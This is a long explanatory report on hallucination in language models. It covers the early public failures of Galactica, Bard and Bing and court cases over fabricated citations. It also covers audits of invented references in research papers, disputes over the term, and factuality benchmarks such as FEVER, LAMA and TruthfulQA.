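On 15 November 2022 Meta published Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, textbooks and reference works. Meta said the model could "store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge", and put a demonstration online where anyone could request a literature review or an encyclopaedia article. Meta warned on the website that language models are "prone to hallucinate text".

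Scientists tried Galactica on subjects they knew and published its errors. When asked for a paper on creating avatars, the model cited a non-existent paper and attributed it to a real researcher in the field. Other users got a confident article on the history of bears in space, and some got offensive text. Meta took the demo down on 17 November.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" of a model that could hold a conversation and answer follow-up questions. The announcement warned that the model sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, and users soon found such errors. Teresa Kubacka, a data scientist, invented a physical phenomenon called a "cycloidal inverted electromagnon" and asked ChatGPT about it. ChatGPT's explanation and references looked so plausible that she checked whether she had accidentally named something real. OpenAI kept the service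 online, and its executives announced that it had reached a million users within five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

Both companies had warned users, so the warnings can't explain the different outcomes. Nor is ChatGPT's success evidence that it made fewer errors. The most likely explanation, although this is an inference, is that the companies offered the two systems for different purposes. Meta had offered Galactica as a scientific tool, so a false citation was a failure at its main task. Galactica's early critics were also specialists who could recognise the errors immediately. ChatGPT's users could ask it to draft an email, write a poem or repair code, and for many of these tasks an invented fact did little harm or the user could test the result. Meta may also have had more to lose from bad publicity than OpenAI, which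 was much less well known.

### The Bard and Bing demonstrations

Google and Microsoft both presented chatbots in the first full week of February 2023. Google's advertisement for Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, included a question about discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope. Bard answered that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers pointed out that a European telescope in Chile had photographed one in 2004.

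Microsoft's new version of its search engine Bing combined an OpenAI model with web search. In the company's demonstration, Bing summarised a quarterly report from the clothing retailer Gap and gave an operating margin of 5.9%. Dmitri Brereton, an engineer who later checked the demonstration, found that the margin in the report was 4.6% and that the 5.9% figure appeared nowhere in it. Unlike Bard, which had made a factual error when answering a question without a source, Bing had retrieved the document and still summarised it unfaithfully.

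Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about 8% on 8 February, cutting its market value by roughly $100 billion. News reports connected the fall with Bard's mistake, but Google had also held a launch event that day that disappointed investors, so it is unclear how much of the fall the mistake caused. A few days later Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of Google Search, told the German newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* that minimising hallucinations was one of the company's fundamental tasks.

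### Three court cases

In the best-known legal case about hallucination, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury in a federal court in New York, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case. Mata's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply and cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database maintained by Damien Charlotin of HEC Paris. When the court and Avianca's lawyers questioned the decisions, Mata's lawyers initially stood by them and submitted what they said were copies. ChatGPT had generated these too, and they contained more false citations.

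On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Court rules require a lawyer's claims to rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Castel ruled that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and punished them for defending the false cases as well as for citing them.

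Courts had ruled on similar cases before *Mata v. Avianca* made the problem famous. Charlotin lists an April 2023 ruling in which a Brazilian electoral court fined a lawyer over a submission written partly with ChatGPT. That May, an Australian court found that a man representing himself had cited fictitious authorities, and suggested he might have used AI.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could apply for a bereavement discount up to 90 days after the airline issued his ticket. He relied on that answer, but Air Canada did not allow applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, heard by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website and, as the tribunal understood its defence, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.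 In February 2024 the tribunal rejected both arguments, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The chatbot's wrong answer could have come from an older system with prewritten replies, although writers often cite this decision as a case of a language model hallucinating. The conversation took place in November 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The ruling matters because it held a company responsible for what its chatbot told a customer, regardless of the technology it used.

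Mark Walters, an American radio host and gun rights activist, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia in June 2023 (*Walters v. OpenAI*). A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a legal complaint, and its summary said Walters was accused of embezzling money from an organisation as one of its officers. Walters had never held the post, and the real complaint did not accuse him of anything. Judge Tracie Cason ruled in OpenAI's favour in May 2025. She held that a reader in the journalist's position could not reasonably have taken the output as fact, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors. She also held that Walters had not shown negligence or "actual malice", which in American defamation law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is.

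In these cases, the lawyers who filed the false text and the company that used a chatbot to serve its customers had to pay, but the developer did not. None of the rulings required anyone to make a model more accurate.

### Counting false citations in court

In May 2025 Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote in his post on *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) that he had been naive to expect publicity about *Mata* to warn other lawyers off the same mistake. Charlotin had begun his database the month before. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin was teaching about language models in law when he noticed how little data existed on the subject.

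Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and occasionally one in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. His list had 149 entries in early June 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. Robert reported the latest published count, 2,334, on 23 November 2026. Hicks notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. The United States accounted for 1,116 cases when the total stood at 1,600, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). American cases are easier for Charlotin to find because court records there are more accessible, so the figures can't show that American litigants are more careless than others.

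The total also understates how often false material reaches a court. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, gives three likely reasons: many errors go unnoticed, judges don't mention every error that someone notices, and the major legal databases omit most decisions by American state trial courts. Charlotin nevertheless told Robert that he did not think there were "that many cases, all things considered". These views are compatible, because even several times 2,334 would be small compared with the number of filings courts receive in a year.

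The number of cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth had 117 by late November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. Lawyers' use of AI does not appear to have fallen over the same period. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law students working at firms in the summer of 2026 said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

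Some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin adds older cases. His total rose by 879 between 17 May and 23 November, but only 493 cases in the quarterly figures date from July or later. If he had added every case promptly, the other 386 would all date from the last six weeks of the second quarter, leaving only 49 for its first seven weeks. He probably added many of them months late, so the counts for the most recent quarters are likely to rise.

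Judges have become less willing to excuse lawyers for not knowing about the problem. The Straits Times reports that a Louisiana lawyer wrote a draft with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. When his clerk found false quotations in it, he asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented their sources. In May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000, ordered him to take a course on AI and wrote that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse". Lawyers also need to check the results of specialised legal search tools, for which UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites error rates of 17% to 33%.

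### References to papers that do not exist

False citations also appeared in AI research papers. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-generated text, reported 100 hallucinated citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine learning conferences. They appeared in about fifty of the several thousand accepted papers, and authors and reviewers who worked on language models had missed them. GPTZero had a commercial interest in finding them, and a list of examples can't show how much of the problem is new, because authors made mistakes in references long before ChatGPT.

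Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, a preprint from May 2026, to answer that question. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN hold preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing, in biology, and in the social sciences respectively, while PubMed Central holds published biomedical articles. The team looked only for references whose titles did not exist, and proceeded as follows:

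1. A program extracted each title and searched for it in two large databases of academic work. It found 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model identified unmatched entries that were probably not academic references, such as news articles. Removing these reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%.
3. The program extracted the remaining titles more carefully and searched again, which reduced the share to 1.54%.
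4. The team looked up what was left in Google Scholar, and accepted a reference if the search found the work or consistent citations of it in several papers.

The references that remained were not all inventions. Some were real works missing from the databases, and others had formatting that confused the program. These ordinary failures had already occurred before language models were in wide use, and their share stayed fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated that share as a baseline and estimated the excess above it with a regression. In simplified form:

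estimated hallucination rate = current unmatched share − unmatched share before language models

Suppose 0.80% of references were unmatched before 2023 and 1.19% are unmatched now. The estimated hallucination rate is the difference, 0.39%. In a set of 100,000 references, 1,190 would be unmatched and about 390 of them would be hallucinations, but the method could not identify which ones.

The team's estimates for August 2025, the last month of arXiv data, were:

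| Collection | Estimated rate | Roughly one reference in | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 260 | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 480 | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 52 | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 370 | 8,140 |

SSRN had by far the highest rate, but PubMed Central had the most invented references because it is much larger. The team estimated 146,932 invented references across the four collections for all of 2025, assuming the trends continued after August.

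The method depends on the baseline remaining constant. If the databases had become slower to add new papers, or authors had begun citing more obscure works, the unmatched share would have risen even if language models had no effect. Other evidence suggests these changes are unlikely to explain the whole increase. Across arXiv's subfields, the rate was higher where abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing, with a correlation of 0.44, and individual papers followed the same pattern. But the steepest rise began in mid-2024, well after researchers had started using chatbots to write. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because AI search and research assistants that supply citations automatically arrived later, but they did not test this.

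Most of the affected papers contained a few invented references among many real ones, as would be expected if authors had accepted a chatbot's suggestions without checking each one. Review caught only a minority of the errors. The team estimated that 78.8% of non-existent references submitted to arXiv passed its moderators, and when they traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. They consider their totals a lower bound, partly because a title search cannot detect a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't make.

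### Why readers miss the errors

Experiments with readers help explain why such errors go unnoticed. In a 2026 experiment at Radboud University in the Netherlands, readers rated a fluent chatbot that made errors about as highly as one that answered correctly. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a separate study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, in which people trusted a chatbot more when its style was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Giving them a way to verify the answers made them more sceptical.

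Warnings can also help. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) showed 419 people genuine and hallucinated answers, and found that people rated the hallucinated ones as less accurate when warned about possible errors. Someone who has just read a warning in an experiment is probably more alert than someone who has seen the same notice under every answer for months. The lawyers in the court cases also failed to check, even though they had professional reasons to do so.

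### From public errors to research priorities

Writers at the time of ChatGPT's launch or soon afterwards connected it with the increased attention to hallucination. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, observe that researchers, developers and journalists were quick to write about its errors. Bentley and Naughtin (July 2023) reported in *Both humans and AI hallucinate — but not in the same way* that trust had fallen as users discovered mistakes, and that a growing research effort aimed to reduce them. They did not show that the loss of trust caused the research.

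Some researchers state why they studied hallucination. Nahar and colleagues attribute concern about it to the widespread adoption of language models. Zhao and colleagues introduce their audit with reports of invented material in court filings, government documents and scientific papers, including GPTZero's report on NeurIPS. These statements link the two studies to public events, but both studies measure errors or their effects on readers rather than trying to make models more accurate.

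There is less evidence about the companies that build the models. Within days of Bard's mistake, Raghavan described reducing hallucinations as fundamental, but Google's researchers had been measuring groundedness a year earlier. Lawsuits or the fall in Alphabet's share price may have led developers to spend more on factuality, since a company that loses customers or pays damages over false answers has a reason to reduce them, but this is an inference. All kinds of research on language models also expanded rapidly after 2022, so the number of papers on hallucination would probably have grown even without the court cases.

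## How the research field grew and what its members mean by the word

Research on language models expanded after 2022, so the share of language-model papers that deal with hallucination is a better guide to researchers' interest in it than the number of such papers. *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimated this share for January 2022 to March 2025 as part of a survey of research on all the limitations of language models.

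### Counting the papers

The team collected 245,835 papers. (They also print a total of 246,799, but their counts for the separate sources add up to the lower figure.) About 227,000 were arXiv preprints on language, machine learning, artificial intelligence or computer vision. The other 18,578 came from the main publication venues for language research and from ICLR, a machine learning conference. The team then narrowed the collection and sorted what was left:

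1. A program kept papers with at least one of 90 keywords in the title or abstract. This left 64,110.
2. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, rated each abstract from 0 to 5 for how fully it discussed the limitations of language models. The team kept the 14,648 papers with a rating of 3 or more.
3. Two clustering methods grouped these papers by topic, using the sentences that described a limitation.

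To check the ratings in the second step, people labelled 445 abstracts by hand. The team measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). The model's agreement with people was 0.74, and people's agreement with each other was 0.75. One master's student labelled 195 of the abstracts alone, which makes the human labels less reliable as a check. The model also tended to rate abstracts too high, which may have let in some papers that barely discuss limitations.

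The first clustering method, HDBSCAN with BERTopic, groups similar texts and gives each paper at most one topic. The second, LlooM, creates a list of topics and uses a language model to assign each paper as many of them as apply. Both methods found a group of papers on hallucination, but of the arXiv papers that at least one method put in this group, only 48% were put there by both.

### A large rise without a significant trend

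The first and third rows below give the team's LlooM results as a share of language-model papers. The second and fourth rows divide hallucination's share by the sum of the shares for all topics, which shows how the topic grew relative to other limitations.

| Hallucination as a share of | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model papers, arXiv | 1.28% | 4.14% | 4.64% | 4.40% |
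| All topic assignments, arXiv | 4.1% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 7.8% |
| Language-model papers, conferences and journal | 3.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | no data |
| All topic assignments, conferences and journal | 11.4% | 12.5% | 13.3% | no data |

Hallucination's share of language-model papers on arXiv rose by 223% in 2023. Within research on limitations, however, Kostikova and colleagues found no statistically significant upward trend for hallucination in the LlooM results.

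Research on hallucination grew partly because limitations research as a whole was growing. Suppose that in one year 100 of every 1,000 language-model papers discuss limitations, and 10 of those discuss hallucination. The next year, 300 of every 1,000 discuss limitations, and 32 of those discuss hallucination. Hallucination's share of language-model papers has risen from 1% to 3.2%, but its share of limitations research has hardly changed, from 10% to 10.7%.

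The conference and journal papers come close to this pattern. The arXiv papers don't, because hallucination research there also grew faster than research on other limitations in 2023. Hallucination's share of arXiv language-model papers grew by a factor of 3.2. The growth of limitations research accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and hallucination's larger share of that research accounts for the remaining factor of 2.1.

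The rest of the explanation is in the statistical test. The Mann-Kendall test compares every pair of quarters and counts how often the later one has the higher share:

τ = (pairs in which the share rose − pairs in which it fell) / all pairs

Thirteen quarters make 78 pairs, and the team's τ of 0.38 means that hallucination's share rose in about 54 of them and fell in about 24. The standard formula gives a p-value of about 0.08 for this result, above the usual limit of 0.05. The test detects steady movement in one direction, but the share jumped and then levelled off after mid-2023, so any two quarters after that were about as likely to show a fall as a rise.

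The other clustering method gave a significant result (τ = 0.51, p = 0.017). Statistical significance therefore depends on which papers a program counts as about hallucination, and the non-significant result is weak evidence that nothing changed. Both methods suggest that hallucination became a larger part of limitations research. In the yearly figures, most of that change came in 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT.

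The number of arXiv papers that passed the keyword filter doubled from 13,361 in 2023 to 27,700 in 2024. Hallucination's share of them stayed constant, so the number of papers on hallucination probably doubled too.

Simple keyword counts are less reliable because they can include unrelated papers. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues show the field's growth with a chart of articles in Scopus, a database of academic work, that contain "hallucination" together with "NLP" or "AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. A psychiatric study that used AI to analyse the speech of patients who hear voices would match this search, as would a paper on enlarging photographs of faces. Maleki and colleagues ran similar searches and had to discard papers of both kinds. Narayanan Venkit's team used the chart only as an illustration and chose the papers for their main analysis separately.

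### Surveys and shared tasks

Ziwei Ji and colleagues first posted their survey of hallucination in text generation in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT. They organised it around the tasks of the time, such as summarisation, translation and dialogue, and added a section on large language models in a later version. The survey gave intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination their standard definitions and brought together measures and remedies that specialists in each task had developed separately. There was already enough work to survey in early 2022, which supports the view that ChatGPT enlarged an existing field.

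More surveys followed. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, searched three databases for surveys on hallucination in language processing and found 12 from 2024, more than from any other year. Their search ended in May 2025, so it can't show whether the number fell after 2024. The count is also imprecise. It includes reviews of ChatGPT in veterinary medicine and psychiatry that treat hallucination as one risk among several, and it omits surveys that existed only as preprints, which the three databases didn't cover. The team's count of papers on hallucination in computer code rose from 5 in 2023 to 20 in 2024, with 13 more in the first months of 2025.

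Lamba and colleagues compare their 2026 survey with ten earlier ones on 13 aspects, such as whether a survey discusses causes in the training data. Theirs covers all 13 and no other covers more than six, but they chose the aspects to match their own framework. Their literature search began with 157 articles, of which they kept 30. They excluded 58 of the rest because they could not get the full text. The search covered 2020 to 2025, so it, like the other counts here, does not measure how much work appeared in 2026.

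Researchers in language processing also organise shared tasks, in which teams build systems for the same problem and the organisers score them on the same data. Timothee Mickus and colleagues ran the first SHROOM task in 2024, as part of the annual SemEval series. They collected 4,000 outputs from systems that translated, paraphrased or wrote dictionary definitions, and had five people judge whether each output was a hallucination. Competing systems had to predict the majority verdict and the proportion of judges who called the output a hallucination. If three of the five did, the ideal answers were "hallucination" and 0.6.

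Forty-two teams took part. Most beat the organisers' simple baseline, but even the best systems' results were consistent with guessing on the harder items. A 2025 edition, Mu-SHROOM, covered 14 languages and required systems to mark the exact words that were hallucinated. Forty-three teams made 2,618 submissions. The organisers reported high disagreement among the human annotators, so part of the difficulty was deciding which words counted as hallucinated.

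### A professional society's view

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a report on the future of AI research in March 2025. A panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote it with other contributors. In the chapter on factuality and trustworthiness, Henry Kautz of the University of Virginia called improving the factuality of language models "arguably the biggest area of AI research today".

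Publication counts don't show that hallucination alone is the most studied limitation of language models. Kostikova's team assigned 4.6% of arXiv language-model papers to hallucination in 2024 and 7.1% to reasoning. Another 12% went to a broad group on the trustworthiness of models, which shared few papers with the hallucination group. Together these two groups make up about 16%, more than any other limitation, so it is easier to defend calling factuality the most studied limitation if the term includes trustworthiness in general. The trustworthiness group is mixed, though, and includes complaints that ChatGPT is a closed commercial product.

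AAAI also surveyed its research community. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 53% were in North America. They could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, but the report gives no such figure for factuality, so the percentages below have an unknown base:

- Over 75% said factuality and trustworthiness were relevant to their own research.
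- Around 60% disagreed that either problem would soon be solved.
- 73% rated research on new neural network designs as important for factuality, and 70% said the same of external fact-checking tools.
- 59% agreed that trustworthiness, as currently formulated, is ill-defined.

The first figure probably overstates the whole community's interest, since people who work on a topic are more likely to answer questions about it. The second is more informative, because these respondents had reason to know the problem well. Some added that researchers should focus on reducing risk instead of trying to "solve" factuality.

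Sixteen months later, the society still treated the problem as open. In *AAAI presidential panel*, Smith (2026) announced a video discussion with Kautz, Oren Etzioni and Kush Varshney, whose topics included why preventing false outputs "remains AI's toughest problem".

### What researchers mean by the word

As the number of papers on hallucination grew, researchers came no closer to agreeing on what the word meant. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues searched the main archive of computational linguistics for papers published by 19 April 2024 and kept 103 that dealt substantially with hallucination. The largest group, 38 papers, concerned conversational systems. The team found 31 frameworks for defining hallucination, each combining properties such as fluency, confidence, contradiction of the source and conflict with real-world facts. Only 29 papers explicitly adopted an existing framework.

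Of the 103 papers, 44 define the term but 87 measure hallucination, so at least 43 measure something they do not define. A reader can sometimes infer the meaning from the measure. In a paper that reports CHAIR scores, for example, hallucination must mean mentioning objects that are missing from an image. This is harder when the measure is a general score of similarity to a reference text.

The meaning of "hallucination" depends partly on the task. Definitions in translation papers mostly concern output that cannot be verified against the source sentence, while those for conversational systems also include factual errors. Papers on data augmentation, the use of generated text as extra training material, often give no definition. Maleki and colleagues found the same variety in a wider search. They searched fourteen databases up to 1 October 2023 and, from about 3,750 records, extracted 333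 definitions, either stated in a paper or inferred from one it cited. They concluded that no consistent definition existed and that some of the properties attributed to hallucination contradicted each other. They then had ChatGPT summarise the definitions in each field, which was risky because ChatGPT can itself hallucinate.

Even the number of papers counted as hallucination research depends on how the term is defined. Kostikova's team had a language model classify conference and journal papers under hallucination if they discussed false information, descriptions of non-existent content or text unfaithful to its context. arXiv papers qualified if they mentioned "inaccuracies or fabricated content". A paper about ordinary inaccuracy could therefore qualify more easily in the arXiv collection, so the percentages for the two collections are not strictly comparable.

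Programmers have stretched the term further. Gao and colleagues describe code hallucination as plausible code that relies on fabricated or unsupported elements, such as a call to a function that does not exist in the named library, which is much like citing a non-existent book. But their categories also include a program that sorts a list correctly by a different method from the one requested, and code that fails because the user has an older version of a library. Many programmers would call the first a failure to follow instructions and the second a compatibility bug. Gao's team list how to distinguish a hallucination from an ordinary mistake as an open problem.

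Narayanan Venkit's team also surveyed people who work with language models and received 171 usable responses. About three quarters of the respondents were at universities, and more than two thirds worked directly on language processing. The team recruited through emails, social media and a random selection of leading American universities, so the respondents may not represent the field. The published percentages fit a total of 162 respondents better than 171, which suggests that some answers were missing.

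More than 92% of respondents considered hallucination a weakness of language models, and about 12% connected it with creativity, such as in storytelling or image generation. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least a few people held both views. This is reasonable, since an invented character who is useful in a novel would be harmful in a biography. The team also asked respondents to define the term and sorted their answers into 12 frameworks. Most mentioned factual accuracy or faithfulness to the input.

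### The dispute over the name

Some researchers object to the word "hallucination." According to Maleki and colleagues, Ji's team justified it with a medical definition, in which a waking person perceives something without an appropriate external stimulus. By analogy, generated text can seem to be based on something real when nothing supports it.

In 2023 the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo rejected this analogy in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. According to Maleki's team, they had two objections. The first is that a language model has no senses, so it cannot misperceive anything, and its errors come from data and prompts. The second is that the metaphor links a software fault with a symptom of schizophrenia, which could undermine efforts to reduce the stigma of mental illness. Østergaard and Nielbo suggested using the names of familiar reasoning errors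 instead, such as "hasty generalisation" for a strong claim based on too little data. That term describes some false answers well, but it is an awkward description of a made-up book title.

"Confabulation" is the most common medical alternative. In psychology it means producing false memories without intending to deceive. One of Narayanan Venkit's respondents preferred it for this reason, and it suits the AAAI report's account of language models as rebuilding information from scattered traces instead of looking it up in a fixed store. The comparison works best for closed-book questions and less well for a summary that contradicts an article in the prompt, because the model did not have to remember the information. Maleki's team add that confabulation is also associated with mental health conditions, so switching to it would not remove the concern about stigma. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues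 complicated the term further in 2024 by using it only for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily when a model answers the same question again.

"Fabrication" avoids the medical association of "hallucination". In the practitioner survey, 54% preferred "hallucination" or had no alternative, and about 40% of the others named "fabrication". A respondent who favoured it said that "hallucination" made AI seem human. Another objected that "fabrication" suggests intention, which a model does not have. The word also excludes some errors, such as a false date that a model copies from an unreliable website.

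Maleki's team suggest calling many of these errors "fact fabrication" and their cause "stochastic parroting". The second phrase comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, who described language models as "stochastic parrots" that string together sequences from their training data without reference to meaning. The phrase has a drawback as a name for errors, because on this account a model produces its correct answers in the same way.

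*ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by the University of Glasgow philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argued that "hallucination" wrongly suggests that the system normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it. They preferred "bullshit", as defined by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a liar cares what the truth is and tries to hide it, while a bullshitter is indifferent to it. They argued that ChatGPT is designed to produce convincing text with no concern for truth, so its output is bullshit even when it happens to be correct. They worried that "hallucination" would mislead the public and policymakers about the nature of the problem and which remedies could work, and they criticised "confabulation" on similar grounds.

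The term "bullshit", meaning speech produced without regard for truth, fits pretraining because the training objective doesn't measure truth. It fits a finished chatbot less well, because developers may also have trained it to give answers that people judge correct, to consult documents or to admit ignorance. And if all output is bullshit, a researcher who wants to count the false statements still needs another word for them.

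In 2026 Bender and Nanna Inie proposed "undesirable output". This phrase does not imply that the software has perception, memory or attitudes, and it defines a fault by what a person wanted from the system. An invented quotation, for example, would be undesirable in a legal brief but acceptable in a play. But the phrase also covers insults, dangerous instructions and badly formatted tables, so a researcher studying false statements would have to add a narrower description.

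The reasons for keeping the term "hallucination" are mostly practical. Researchers can search for it to find work on such errors from the late 2010s onwards, and the public already knows the word. Dictionaries chose "hallucinate" as a word of the year in 2023, and Dictionary.com reported a 46% increase in searches for it. This familiarity is also the strongest reason to worry that the metaphor is misleading, since many people who use the word have never read a technical definition.

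Replacing the word "hallucination" would not settle which outputs researchers should count. Two evaluators could both adopt "fabrication" and still disagree about whether a true statement missing from the source qualifies. Narayanan Venkit's team recommend that authors document the framework they use, and that the field develop standard definitions for "hallucination", "fabrication" and "confabulation". Liu and colleagues' formal definition from 2025 would meet the first recommendation, but researchers have not settled on it. In 2026, *HalluWorld* adopted it, while Lamba and colleagues used a broader one.

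## Testing models on facts about the world

Evaluators can measure false statements without agreeing on a name for them, as long as the test specifies the questions and the evidence used to judge each answer. The tests in this section compare models' statements with facts about the world, or with a reference used in their place, such as Wikipedia. Researchers have introduced a new test every year or two since 2018, usually to cover something earlier tests missed or because models had come close to full marks on existing ones.

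### FEVER: checking claims against Wikipedia

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) published *FEVER*, a set of 185,445 short claims for programs to check against Wikipedia. Annotators wrote the claims from sentences in the introductions of about 50,000 popular pages, then altered many of them, for instance by negating a claim or replacing a name. Other annotators, who knew the page but not the original sentence, labelled each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to decide from Wikipedia. For supported and refuted claims, they also marked the sentences that justified the label.

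A program gets credit for "supported" or "refuted" only if it also returns the right evidence. One claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States. To confirm it, a program has to find one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's population rank. The team's own system searched for pages, selected sentences from them and passed those to an entailment classifier. It labelled 50.9% of the test claims correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing. When it also had to return the right evidence, its score fell to 31.9%.

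Experts who searched Wikipedia without a time limit found that the ordinary annotators had marked only 72% of the relevant sentences, so a program could be penalised for finding valid evidence that the annotators had missed. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) describes a partial remedy, in which the organisers of a competition reviewed the new evidence that competing systems found and added it to the test set.

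Later collections made the task harder. *FEVEROUS* (2021) includes claims that require evidence from tables, and its baseline system scored only 0.18. *CFEVER* (2024), a Chinese collection, cites a finding that 87% of FEVER claims need only one Wikipedia page, although real misinformation may combine several articles. FEVER remains a source of data for fact-checking programs, but people wrote all its claims, so it can measure how well a program checks statements but not how often a language model makes false ones.

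### LAMA: facts as missing words

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) tested which facts models had stored during pretraining. Its test, LAMA, turns facts into sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___". The model assigns a probability to each of about 21,000 words, and the main score is the share of facts for which it ranks the correct word first.

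The best model was BERT-large, which Google had released the year before. It ranked the correct word first for 32.3% of the 34,039 facts in LAMA's largest part. That was only about 10 percentage points better than the team's simplest baseline, which scored 22.0% by ignoring the subject of the sentence and always giving the most common answer for that type of fact. BERT did best on relations with one answer, such as capital cities (74.5%), but in a smaller part of the test it ranked the correct date of birth first for only 1.4% of people.

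Some of BERT's errors were faults of the test. For "Birds have ___", the expected word was "feathers", and BERT ranked "wings" first. *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) criticises LAMA for tending to ignore such alternatives. LAMA also covers only one-word answers, and its results depend on how each sentence is phrased. Petroni and colleagues therefore called their scores a lower bound on what a model knows. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reports that other researchers raised BERT's scores considerably by varying the wording. According to *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024), fill-in-the-blank tests can also underestimate what newer models that write text from left to right know, and researchers now test these models with ordinary questions.

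LAMA always takes the model's top-ranked word as its answer, however low that word's probability, so the model can't abstain. The test also doesn't cover the sentences the model would write for a reader.

### TruthfulQA: questions that invite a misconception

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked models for full-sentence answers to 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. They wanted to measure what they called imitative falsehoods, false answers that a model gives because people have often written them. They wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, and discarded any that it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, which they did not test on the model first.

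An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model could get a perfect score by replying "No comment" every time. The team therefore also judged whether each answer was informative. They graded the answers themselves and compared the models, which had no internet access, with a person who could use the internet and had a suggested two minutes per question.

| Share of answers | Best GPT-3 result | Person |
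|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 58% | 94% |
| Truthful and informative | 21% | 87% |
| False and informative | 42% | 6% |

Larger models generally did worse. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model one sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

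Larger models may have seemed less truthful for at least three reasons. They may reproduce popular errors more accurately because they have learned more about what people write. The questions may also have favored smaller models, since the team had filtered over half of them against the largest GPT-3. And small models may have seemed truthful only because they gave empty answers.

Lin and colleagues had evidence against the second and third explanations. GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend, although nobody had filtered the questions against it. When the team changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the form of the questions did not explain the trend. Smaller models also did better on a multiple-choice version, where a model can't give an empty answer. But no model did significantly better than guessing on that version, which makes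 the differences between them harder to interpret.

Lin and colleagues concluded that scale alone was less promising than training models to do something other than imitate web text. Their answer key was reasonably good. Two outside researchers disagreed with about 6% to 7% of it, and Lin's team suspected that some of those disagreements were the researchers' own mistakes.

### Why TruthfulQA scores now mean something else

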